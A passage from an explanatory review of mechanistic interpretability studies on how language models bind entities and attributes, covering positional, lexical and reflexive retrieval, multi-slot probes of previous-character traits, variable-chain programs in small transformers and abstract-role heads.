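| ale | 1.21 | 2 (lexical) | 3.21 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| jam | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| pie | 1.21 | 1 (reflexive) | 2.21 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| tea | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

With the wide curve, position adds almost as much to "ale" as to "jam", so the lexical term makes "ale" the most likely answer. The narrow curve makes "jam" the most likely answer, although the three weights are unchanged. The fitted curve for gemma-2-2b-it also widens in the middle of the list and narrows towards the end.

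For 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: one positional weight, 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights and three for the width. The researchers fitted them to the results of patching gemma-2-2b-it on the music task. For each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, they ran 150 patches and averaged each group's probability across the patches. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and divided the rest equally between validation and testing.

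### What 0.95 measures

The researchers score the formula by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. To calculate it, take the midpoint m = (p + q)/2 of the distributions p and q, then

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) − ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The full mixture scores 0.95 on average. A model that puts all the probability on the group indicated by position scores 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess over all groups, because the measure heavily penalises misplaced certainty. For example, if the language model gives the positional group a probability of 0.2, a prediction of 1 for that group scores 0.39, regardless of how the language model distributes the remaining 0.8.

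The "95% agreement" reported in the slides is based on averages over 150 patches, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. If the model answered "ale" with certainty in half of the patches and "jam" with certainty in the other half, a formula that gave each word a probability of 0.5 would have a perfect similarity of 1 without matching any single run. The test also uses the same task and the same 20 values of each index as the fitting data, so only the combinations of those values are new.

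Removing or changing parts of the formula shows where the 0.95 comes from. The columns give the answer's place in its group.

| Version of the formula | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Measured positional curve instead of a Gaussian | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Positional term limited to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
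| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian positional term alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the positional group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The lexical term hardly matters when the answer comes first, and the reflexive term hardly matters when the answer comes last, which agrees with the patching results. A Gaussian positional term alone averages 0.76, so allowing position to be imprecise closes more than half of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95. The lexical and reflexive terms account for the rest, so they matter less than the full gap suggests.

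In qwen2.5-7b-it, the mixture scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same task. Putting all the probability on the positional group scored 0.53 to 0.56, about the same as guessing uniformly, which scored 0.54 to 0.58.

### Longer lists or longer texts

A list of 20 groups is also a longer text than a list of five, and length alone might make the model encode position less precisely. To test this, the researchers added filler to lists of 3 to 19 groups until each was as long as a list of 20. If length were the cause, the results for all the lists should have matched those for 20 groups. They were close to the results without filler, so the number of groups matters more than length.

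In another test, the researchers put sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. They wrote 1,000 of these sentences and avoided any that would give the model something new to bind. On the boxes task, gemma-2-2b-it's mixture of mechanisms stayed nearly the same as the text grew to ten times its original length.

In the longest inputs, with up to 500 tokens between groups and about 10,000 in total, the lexical mechanism became weaker, while answers at or near the patched position became slightly more common. Positional information almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this combination might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts, an effect known as "lost in the middle". To confirm this, they would have to show that the mechanisms fail on the same unpatched texts that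 the model gets wrong.

### What changes for accounts based on order

These results narrow the conditions under which the order-based accounts hold, but don't refute them. Retrieval by position works well near the ends of a list, even in lists of 20 groups, and in a short list every group is near an end. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the stories in which Prakash and colleagues traced lookbacks always had two groups, and that the answer was always the last entity in a group. Both choices suit retrieval by position, and the second also excludes questions that need a reflexive pointer.

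The mixture also suggests a different reading of the experiment in which Feng and Steinhardt gave Alice the country of Carol, a person from another context, by copying an activation. They took this activation to hold nothing specific to Carol, but it could have held both a number for the pair and Carol's name. When asked about Alice, the model would then find no match by name, but it could still use the number, which is reliable in a list of two.

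*Mixing Mechanisms* reports that gemma-2-2b-it fell back on position alone when the patch introduced a question about someone absent from the original text, and its answers were scattered around the patched group. Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps don't rule out a lexical component either, because their averaging would have cancelled out anything specific to one name.

### What the formula leaves open about the circuit

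The formula starts from three group numbers that the experimenter already knows. It doesn't show which attention heads compute these numbers, where the model combines them, or why position becomes imprecise. Each term's size depends only on its own index, so the formula also omits interactions that the researchers observed. The lexical effect became stronger and the positional effect weaker when the lexical and positional mechanisms indicated nearby groups, and the lexical effect became weaker when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicated nearby groups.

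Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, looked for order and word identity inside individual heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their texts put nine objects in nine boxes and asked for the box of one object. They selected nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. To find the part of a head that matches order, they calculated

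ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

where q is the query at the last token, k₊ is the key at the box whose place in the list matches the object in the question, and k₋ is the key at a box in another place. Anything unrelated to the match should appear in both averages and cancel. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions in which queries and keys match by order. For word identity, they compared the key at the right box with the key at the same box in a copy of the text that put a different object there.

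Order usually took up two or three directions, and word identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of the correct box and another box moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The directions for order also worked for objects that Lee and colleagues had not used to find them, so they encode more than particular words.

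An attention score is a dot product, so the contributions of order and word identity add up, and a single head can combine them much as the formula does. However, Lee and colleagues measured where the heads attend, not what the model answers, and neither order nor word identity accounts for the whole score. They also didn't look for the reflexive mechanism, which would matter little in their texts because the box always comes after its object.

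Even a clear lexical result doesn't determine which circuit the model uses. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that give a colour for each shape and then an item for each shape. To find the item that goes with "red", the model has to find the red shape and then that shape's item. After training on lists of up to eight shapes, it was perfect on lists of that length but right only 37.2% of the time on longer ones. Patching showed that retrieval in its last layer was almost exclusively positional.

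The researchers then trained the model with images of the shapes in place of the first part of the text, and afterwards with a mixture of images and text. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and retrieval became mainly lexical (which they call "symbolic"). Token order in the text doesn't help the model find a shape that can be anywhere in an image, which may be why it stopped relying on its positional shortcut. Images also make the training sequences longer, but lengthening the text-only sequences with filler tokens raised accuracy only to 57.5%.

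Using the code from *Mixing Mechanisms*, Buzeta and colleagues found a similar but usually smaller difference in released models. The ratio of lexical to positional effects was 2.46 in Qwen 3-VL, which also processes images, and 1.82 in the text-only Qwen 3. The ratio was only about 0.1 higher in the image-processing versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 than in the text-only versions. Because these are commercial models, they may differ in more than their training on images.

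In the small models, blocking attention and training probes showed details of the circuits that patching did not. The positional circuit finds the position of "red" in the first list, separately finds the position of each shape, and compares the positions, without ever joining a colour to its shape. The lexical circuits first copy the colour to the shape's token, then follow one of two routes. Some models use the colour to search for the item, and others use it to find the shape, then search for the item by shape. Patching at the last token classifies both routes as lexical. Which route a model learns can depend on its image encoder and its random starting weights.

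## Two entities represented on one token

Most of the experiments so far concerned the information a token holds about its own pair, but a transformer can also store information there about an earlier pair. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Bob's tokens can attend to Alice's, so the activation at "cool" could record that the previous person was tall. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for such records in the open model Qwen3-32B. They found that one token can hold the traits of two people, but that the model uses the previous person's trait only for some questions.

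### A probe with several classifiers

The researchers prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as "athletic", "patient" or "honest", which is implied by four sentences. George, for example, watches raindrops run down windowpanes and collects smooth stones. The researchers recorded the activation at the period of each sentence, in layer 45 of the model's 64, which gives 32 activations per prompt. They chose periods because these seemed to hold more information about current and past traits than random tokens did.

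At each period, the probe has to name the trait of every character described so far. An ordinary linear probe can't do this because it gives only one answer per activation. If Bob comes second, it would predict the same trait for Alice and Bob at Bob's periods. The multi-slot probe instead has several linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that chooses among them. For an activation h, slot k computes a score for each of the 15 traits:

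z_k = W_kᵀh

The router for character e turns the same activation into weights α_{e,k}, which sum to one. The predicted probabilities for that character's trait are then

p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_{e,k} z_k)

The characters share the classifiers, but each has its own router, so at Bob's periods Alice's router can select a different slot from Bob's. Bogdan and Lindsey trained the classifiers and routers together, without specifying what any slot should do, and tested them on held-out prompts.

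The probe read a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's periods. It also accurately read the previous character's trait from those periods. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first one in the prompt, whose trait remained readable much later.

In the routers, one slot consistently reads the current character's trait and another reads the previous character's. The weights that recover Alice's trait at Bob's periods also recover Bob's trait at Carol's periods. This format identifies entities relative to the current character, unlike the order labels in the earlier experiments, which number entities from the start of the text.

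The table gives the probe's accuracy over all characters and periods, for different numbers of slots. Random guessing would score about 7%.

| Slots | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 46.6% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 51.0% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |

These numbers look low because most of the predictions are about characters more than one back. Each prompt requires 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 predictions, of which 32 are about the current character and 28 about the previous one. If the traits are independent, a probe that is always right about the current character and performs at chance on the rest would score about 27%. Being right about the previous character as well would raise this to about 46%. The measured values for one and two slots are close to these figures.

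A third slot mostly helps with the first character. If the slot always read that character's trait correctly, accuracy would reach about 61%. Qwen3-32B reaches 54.2%, so the information is only partly readable. Bogdan and Lindsey used four slots in their main analysis because more slots added little.

They also fitted a separate classifier for every combination of period and character. These classifiers share no weights and have no routers, but their accuracy followed the same pattern, so the multi-slot design does not cause the difference between near and distant characters.

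When a user and an assistant take turns describing characters, the same two slots appear, and neither belongs to a particular speaker. Whether the speakers describe other people or themselves also makes no clear difference. With five slots, one of the extra slots reads characters that the same speaker described earlier, but this additional structure varies between models.

The relative format could mislead people who label a model's internal features automatically. The usual method is to find the passages where a feature is most active and describe their subject. A feature that means "the previous character is tall" is active while the text describes somebody else, so it may receive the wrong label.

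### What the two correlations mean

Bogdan and Lindsey first compared the weights of the classifiers for the current-entity and previous-entity slots, which have a correlation of 0.11. A correlation of 1 would mean that both classifiers read a trait from the same direction in activation space, and 0 would mean that the directions are perpendicular. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of roughly 84 degrees. As with Smolensky's roles, this near-right angle lets the model add "the previous character is patient" to an activation with little effect on the current character's slot.

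The second comparison is between how the traits are arranged within each slot, regardless of where the directions point. The 15 traits form 105 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated how similar the two traits' weights are in the current-entity slot and in the previous-entity slot. The two lists of similarities have a correlation of 0.34.

A small example shows why the second number is needed. Suppose the current-entity slot uses the first two of four numbers and the previous-entity slot uses the last two:

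- patient is (1, 0, 0, 0) in the current slot and (0, 0, 1, 0) in the previous slot
- calm is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) in the current slot and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) in the previous slot
- ambitious is (0, 1, 0, 0) in the current slot and (0, 0, 0, 1) in the previous slot

Suppose each trait's current-entity and previous-entity directions are at right angles, and in both slots the similarity is 0.8 between patient and calm, 0.6 between calm and ambitious, and 0 between patient and ambitious. The previous-entity slot is then a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, so the correlation between the two slots' similarities would be exactly 1. The measured correlation is 0.34, which indicates that Qwen3-32B doesn't simply rotate the whole set of traits when it moves on to the next character.

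Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides an example close to a rotated copy. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker in a dialogue. The two sets of directions are nearly at right angles, but the similarities among the 171 emotions are highly consistent between them. The studies differ in model, concepts and method, so the contrast doesn't show that traits and emotions follow different rules.

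The correlation of 0.34 is also weaker evidence about the model's format than it may seem. Noise from fitting the classifier weights lowers correlations, and the previous character's trait is harder to read. Fitting the same slot on two halves of the data would show how much noise alone lowers the correlation. A plain tensor product of traits with the roles "current" and "previous" would give a correlation of 1, but the linear transformation that McCoy and colleagues add could stretch the two roles differently and lower it.

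### Who came next, and who conflicts

For the interventions, Bogdan and Lindsey used short lists in which six characters have one trait each. For example, Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, David is brave and Elaine is organized. They ran 200 trials of each experiment, varying the names and traits.

In the first experiment, the question is who came after Alice, and the answer is Bob. In a second text, Alice and Carol swap places, so the answer is David. The researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second text into the first, in every layer. Bob and David have the same traits and places in both texts, so the patch changes only the information their tokens hold about the characters before them. Bob's tokens now indicate that Carol came before him, and David's indicate that Alice did.

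The patch made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely. Copying only the attention keys had a larger effect than copying only the values. This makes sense if the model attends to a token whose previous character is Alice and retrieves the name there. The key has to encode "after Alice", whereas the value only has to supply "David", which it does in both texts. Bogdan and Lindsey compare this to an induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue "John" with "Smith" if "John Smith" occurred earlier.

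The patch replaces everything on the four tokens of each sentence, not just the directions that the probe found. So it shows that the model uses some information about Alice on the next character's tokens, but not that this information is confined to the previous-entity slot.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the model whether any neighbours in the list have opposite traits. None do, but the researchers tried to make the model report a conflict between Alice and Bob. Patching would not have been a fair test, because an activation copied from "cool" in a text where Alice is uncool could already have contained the judgment that the two conflict.

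They therefore used steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. Using 1,000 lists, they took the average activation at a trait word when the previous character was uncool and subtracted the average when the previous character was tall. They added a tenth of this difference to the activation at "cool", so that the token would represent an uncool character before Bob. Stronger steering damaged the activation, and the model sometimes output that Bob's own trait was unknown.

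The effect depended on where they added the vector. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that transforms the activation at each position separately. Steering the input to the MLPs made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely. Steering the keys and values did not induce a conflict. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that MLPs combine the two characters' traits at Bob's token.

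The reversal is good evidence that the steering did more than disrupt the model. When the researchers changed Alice's trait at her own token instead, both directions made "yes" more likely, which suggests general disruption. A further control would be to add the *current-entity* direction for "uncool" at Bob's token. If that had the same effect, the model might be detecting two opposite traits in one character rather than a conflict between neighbours.

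### Who is tall

In the third experiment, the model must answer whether anyone in the list is tall. In one text Alice is tall, and in the other she is funny and nobody is tall. Copying Alice's tokens from the first text into the second pushed the answer towards "yes". Copying Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though the first text had described a tall person before mentioning Bob.

In the fourth experiment, the model has to name the tall character. Alice is tall and Carol is funny in one text, and their traits are swapped in the other. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the answer from Alice to Carol. Copying the activations at Bob's and David's sentences, which contain the previous-entity information, again had no effect. The researchers also mention that steering with previous-entity directions made no difference when they asked the model to recite the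 whole list.

Replacing all of Bob's tokens makes the negative results stronger, because the patch should have changed the answer if the model had used Alice's height from any direction at those tokens. The presence question is especially informative because only the copy on Bob's tokens indicates that anyone in the patched text is tall, so a competing source can't explain why the model failed to answer "yes".

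The evidence that this copy is decodable has a small gap, because the probe was trained to decode traits from four-sentence descriptions, while the interventions use sentences of four tokens. The first two experiments suggest that the short lists also leave information about the previous character, but testing a probe trained on those lists would give more direct evidence.

Ignoring the previous-entity slot may even help the model find names. If it searched both slots for "tall", it would find a match at Alice's tokens and another at Bob's, and might answer "Bob". Searching only the current-entity slot avoids this mistake. This benefit would explain the fourth experiment better than the third, since a second match would do no harm when the question is only whether anyone is tall. But the model may use the same attention heads for both questions.

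A pointer back to Alice's own tokens would also fit these results. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes a similar pattern in smaller models. When a text says that a flower is red in reality and purple in a painting, both colours are decodable at a later mention of the flower, but the model retrieves the colour from its source when asked.

Information can fail to affect a model's answer even when it is decodable from the model's final scores. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives an example in which the correct option Z is 0 or 1, and the model's scores for options 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always chooses option 0, even though Z can be calculated from that score. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small models represent three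 properties of nested brackets, but only one of these properties matters for their performance.

### Two subjects and one object

Some sentences seem to require two bindings on the same token. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on texts like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Linguists call this construction right-node raising. An example in *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* is "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA".

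The object comes last, so the activation at "Alice prepares" can't contain "food". The model has to connect food to both Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming when it reaches "food" or the period after it. The researchers wrote 100 such texts and asked four questions about each, one for every combination of person and verb. They supplied the start of each answer, such as "Alice is the one who prepares", and checked whether the next word was the right object.

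Two control conditions state the same facts without this pressure to represent both entities on one token. One gives each fact its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." The other puts the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so the model can store "prepared food" at Alice's name and "consumed food" at Bob's.

Guessing between the two objects gives 50% accuracy, but even 75% wouldn't show that a model has stored both bindings. A model that stores only that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks would answer the two questions about consuming correctly and guess on the two about preparing, so it would get three out of four right on average.

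Qwen3-32B, the model used in the interventions, scored barely above chance. Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7 also regularly made mistakes, as did some closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they did much better when the object came first.

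The controls show that the models can handle the vocabulary and four facts. But these controls don't fully separate the number of bindings from the difficulty of the grammar, because right-node raising is an unusual way to say something simple. "Food, Alice prepares and Bob consumes" would be a useful additional control because it is also unusual but puts the object before both people.

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the open models fail because of limits on their previous-entity slots. This is plausible for Qwen3-32B, but they didn't check it by intervening on these sentences. The test also requires an immediate answer. A model that writes out its reasoning could first restate the text as four simple sentences and store each fact separately.

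The closed models' success is a behavioural result and doesn't reveal their mechanism. Bogdan and Lindsey propose three possibilities. The models might store a single vector for "Alice prepares" and another for "Bob consumes", both at "food". They might put each person and verb in a shared slot, or they might store one binding at "food" and the other at the period.

A model might not need to store two bindings to answer every question correctly. In the example, each person prepares one thing and consumes the other, so a model that stores only the fact that Alice consumes drinks could infer that she prepares food, and then work out both answers about Bob. Such inference would be harder with three people and three objects. If Alice consumes medicine, she could prepare either food or drinks, and knowing what everyone else consumes wouldn't determine which. A model that answered every question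 about such texts correctly would need more than one binding per object, but finding where it stores them would require examining its activations.

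## Variable chains in short programs

In the texts so far, a symbol's value was a word such as "tall" or "coffee". In a program, it can also be another variable. After b = 8, q = b and z = q, finding the value of z takes three steps. Following references to a value is called dereferencing. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on this task alone, so they could examine it throughout training as well as at the end.

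### The task and the model

Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 each assign a digit or an earlier variable to a letter, and the last, such as "#z:", is a query for a variable's value. The answer is one to four assignments away, with all four distances equally common. The other lines are distractors. Some form their own chains, and others branch off the relevant chain by assigning one of its variables to another letter.

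The first line always contains a digit because there is no earlier variable to refer to. Each later line has a 30% chance of containing a digit and a 70% chance of referring to an earlier variable. When a line refers to a variable, the generator chooses which chain to extend with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so it is 27 times as likely to extend a chain of three assignments as a chain of one. Wu and colleagues added this weighting because models trained on simpler programs could pick the value of the longest chain without following any references. With the weighting, many distractor chains are long too.

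The model has 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and 512 numbers per token in its residual stream. Every character is a separate token. Training consisted of 15 passes through 450,000 programs, with no other text. The trained model answered over 99.9% of the test programs correctly. A second model did about as well after training without 10% of the combinations of letter and digit, so the ability doesn't depend on having memorised those combinations.

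### From z to 8

A person asked for the value of z would probably work backwards, from z to q to b to 8. A transformer can also work forwards. The "b" in "q = b" can attend to the earlier line "b = 8" and copy the 8 before the model has read the question. The "q" in "z = q" can then copy the 8 from that "b", so the model only has to look up z to answer the question.

To see which route the model takes, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions in which the second program had a different digit at the root of the chain, for example 3 instead of 8. If copying one token's activation at one layer changed the answer to 3, that token held the value at that layer. The results show the number moving forwards along the chain:

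| Token that holds the number | Approximate layers | Main heads that bring it there |
|---|---|---|
| "8" in "b = 8" | up to 6 | none, it starts here |
| "b" in "q = b" | 7 to 8 | 6.5 and 7.7 |
| "q" in "z = q" | 8 to 9 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| "z" in the question | 10 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| the final colon | after 11 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third steps, which the researchers see as evidence that the model represents the value similarly at each step.

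This route doesn't explain longer chains as well. In programs with four assignments, patching traced the number only as far as the second line of the chain, although the model answers nearly all such programs correctly. The number may travel by several routes at once, so replacing it at one token changes little.

The model also did well on chains of up to 13 assignments when the answer was not on the first two lines. Copying the number one line at a time along a chain of 13 would take 14 steps, more than a 12-layer model can take. The model might instead combine neighbouring references, as some models that Li and colleagues trained on rearrangements do with neighbouring actions. Or the long chains may be easier than they look. If these programs also had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, so the model would have at most four digits to choose from.

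### Three phases of training

For the first 800 training steps, the model answered correctly about 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random. It had learned only that the answer is a digit and not a letter.

Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for thousands of steps. During this phase, the model mostly answered with the digit on the first line, or with the digit on the second line if there was one. It was right in over 90% of the programs whose answer was on line 1 and in about 65% of those whose answer was on line 2. These shortcuts work because of how the programs were generated. The first line starts a chain early, and the cubed weighting, which prevents a different shortcut, keeps extending that chain, so the question often leads back to line 1.

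In the third phase, accuracy rose from 56% to 99% and eventually above 99.9%, for chains of all four lengths. Wu and colleagues date the start of this phase to step 34,000 in their text but to step 14,000 in their figures. Six training runs with different random starting weights went through the same three phases.

The long plateau may have to do with how attention learns. Zhao and Du (2026) argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that a head that has settled on the wrong token receives very little signal to change. If a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the right one a weight of A, the gradient on the right token's score is proportional to A(1 − A). This product is 0.25 when the weights are equal, but 0.0099 when the right token gets 1% of the attention.

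Zhao and Du apply the argument to frequent symbols such as "=" and ";", which they think capture attention early in training. When they blocked the gradients from these symbols in a small transformer, it learned to use variables sooner. The same argument could apply to heads that have learned to attend to line 1, but nobody has tested this on Wu and colleagues' programs.

### The shortcut that stayed

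Once the model could follow references, it dropped its shortcut for line 2 but kept the one for line 1. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has at least two assignments, the first layer moves the digit to the final colon, before the heads in layers 6 to 9 could have followed the chain. Replacing the digit at the colon changed the answer in over 80% of programs with a line-1 answer, even at the end of training.

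The shortcut also causes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines, although it was trained on programs of only one length. It remained accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A mechanism that can follow a chain to line 2 should also be able to follow one to line 1, so the model seems not to use it there.

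The researchers conclude that the general mechanism is built on top of the shortcut and overrides it only when needed. But the model would have to follow the chain to determine whether line 1 has the right answer, so it is unclear how the override could happen only when needed. The colon could hold the digit from line 1 as a default, while the later heads carry only digits from other lines. A digit from another line would replace the default if it arrived, and the model would need no separate step to choose between the two methods.

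This design is my guess, but it can be tested. In a program whose answer is on line 1, a researcher could insert a digit from another line partway along the chain. If my guess is right, the model should output the inserted digit. The existing experiments show that the shortcut and the general mechanism coexist, but not that one depends on the other.

### Following the value without the name

All of these interventions change only the digit at the root. The letters and references are the same in both runs, so a copied activation carries the same information about names as the one it replaces. The table above therefore traces the value but doesn't show how the model matches the "b" in "q = b" to the line that defines b, or where it keeps the name it needs for that match.

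In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on sequences such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, with addition modulo 59. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the letter before it and copies the letter's name, while the equals sign at the end copies the names of the letters to be added. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose copied name matches. Exoo and colleagues calculated the attention scores for pairs of letters directly from the weights and found that they were highest when the two letters were the same. However, each variable in this task is assigned a number directly, so the model never has to follow a chain.

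In pretrained models, tracing only the value can miss most of the process. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave such models chains like K = apple, B = K, D = B. They changed the root word in some tests and redirected one of the references in others. In Qwen3-8B, the word stayed at its original token until about layer 32 of 36, almost regardless of chain length. The references affected the question's tokens in earlier layers, starting with the reference nearest the question. So this model mostly passes pointers and fetches the value at the end, whereas the model of Wu and colleagues passes the value from line to line.

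The pretrained models also failed on shorter chains. Thirteen of them reliably followed chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Jin and colleagues then trained a small correction to Qwen3-8B's activations at one layer, with 65,537 trainable parameters, without changing the model's own weights. Accuracy on chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5% to 99%. With the correction, information about which chain each line belonged to spread much further through the program, so the model's weights could already support a longer computation than it normally performs.

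### Separate places for names and values

Wu and colleagues looked for the variable names in a separate experiment. They took the activations entering layer 6 at the right-hand side of each line in the chain and reduced them to 256 principal components. They then trained one classifier to predict the number on the right of the line and another to predict the letter on the left, both with a penalty that favours using few components. They kept 10 components for numbers and 26 for letters.

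They then swapped only these components between two programs. Swapping the number components had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the letter components did in 87.08%.

The second figure is more informative about binding. At the "8" in "b = 8", the model has the number from the start because it is the token's own identity. The letter b belongs to a different token, so attention must have copied it there. The activation at "8" then contains both a name to search for and a value to return, which the model needs to resolve the "b" in the next line. Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory in this sense. Each line has an entry that other lines can find by its variable name, and attention heads read the value from one entry and write it to another.

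It is less certain that names and values are fully separate. The paper doesn't report how often swapping the letter components also disturbed the number, whether the two sets overlap, or what happened when random components were swapped. The set sizes are also hard to interpret. There are exactly 10 digits and 26 letters, so the sizes may reflect how the classifiers selected components rather than how much space the model uses.

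The model doesn't seem to gather the entries into one table. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all variables from the newline at the end of each line. The best probe correctly read 30.87% of the assigned variables and recovered the complete state in 8.90% of cases. The second figure may overstate how well the complete state can be recovered, because only one variable has been assigned after the first line. If every line counted equally, a probe that recovered the state only after the first line would already score 6.25%. The poor recovery is consistent with a memory spread over the lines, and Tang and colleagues also found no complete record for boxes.

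### What clusters of variable names show

Zhao and Du also looked for variable identities in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They generated 1,000 random programs with 26 variables and took the layer 20 activations wherever a program refers to a variable. They trained a sparse linear probe to predict the variable's letter and kept the 30 dimensions with the largest coefficients. They then plotted the activations in these dimensions using UMAP, which projects high-dimensional points onto a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. The plot shows a distinct cluster for each letter. Zhao and Du take this as confirmation that the model has an abstract code for each variable that doesn't depend on the surrounding program.

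The clusters can't support that conclusion, because the probe keeps the dimensions that tell letters apart and discards those that would show an influence of context. Suppose an activation had two numbers. The first is 1 for "a" and 2 for "b", and the second is anything from 0 to 100, depending on the surrounding code. An "a" would often be closer to a "b" in similar code than to another "a". But a probe for letters would keep only the first number, so the plot would show two perfect clusters.

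The activations also come from the variable's own token. Finding the letter there shows little about binding, just as finding "Alice" at the token "Alice" would. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the name had to be readable at a different token.

Zhao and Du don't report the probe's accuracy on held-out programs or an intervention on the 30 dimensions. Testing on held-out programs would rule out overfitting, but a probe that reads the letter from its own token would probably still pass. A better test would use programs where the same letter names two different variables, such as a local variable x in each of two functions. The two uses of x should form separate clusters if the clusters represent bindings, but share one if they represent letters.

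In the paper's causal test, Zhao and Du switched off the eight attention heads that attend most strongly from a variable to its definition, then had the model fill in a missing variable name in real code. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model and language | All heads | Without the eight selected heads | Without eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 33.5 | 26.5 | 29.5 |
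| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 30.4 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 89.0 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 86.1 | 82.1 | 86.2 |

The selected heads matter more than random ones in all four rows, though for Llama in Python the random heads account for 4 of the 7 points lost. Qwen still fills in most names without the selected heads, so it must have other ways of finding them. These results don't depend on the clusters, and the model could use these heads whether or not the 30 dimensions affect its answers.

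*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tests whether activations represent a variable's job in a program, such as keeping track of a maximum, and includes the kind of comparison that the cluster plot lacks. It pairs each variable that has a given job with a similar one that doesn't, and compares the probes with classifiers given only the variable's name or only the preceding code. The probes reached an average precision of 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. In a comparison that left the names unchanged, the name classifier scored 0.50 but the code classifier scored 0.75, so surface patterns in the code already indicate a good deal about what a variable does.

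## Abstract roles in ABA and ABB sequences

Variables in a program have names, such as b or q, but only repetition marks the roles in the syllable patterns that Marcus and his colleagues played to infants, such as "ga na ga". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models a written version of this task. A typical prompt contains two ABA examples, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", and the start of a third, "ks ixe". The model should continue with "ks". After two ABB examples, it should continue with "ixe". The researchers drew the tokens at random and never reused one in another example, so knowing the words doesn't help. Llama-3.1-70B, their main model, was right 95% of the time.

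### Three types of attention head

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages, with a different type of attention head for each:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within an example. At the second "iac", they attend to the first "iac" and copy a vector that encodes that word's place in the example instead of the word itself. The second "iac" now carries the role "same as the first word", or A.
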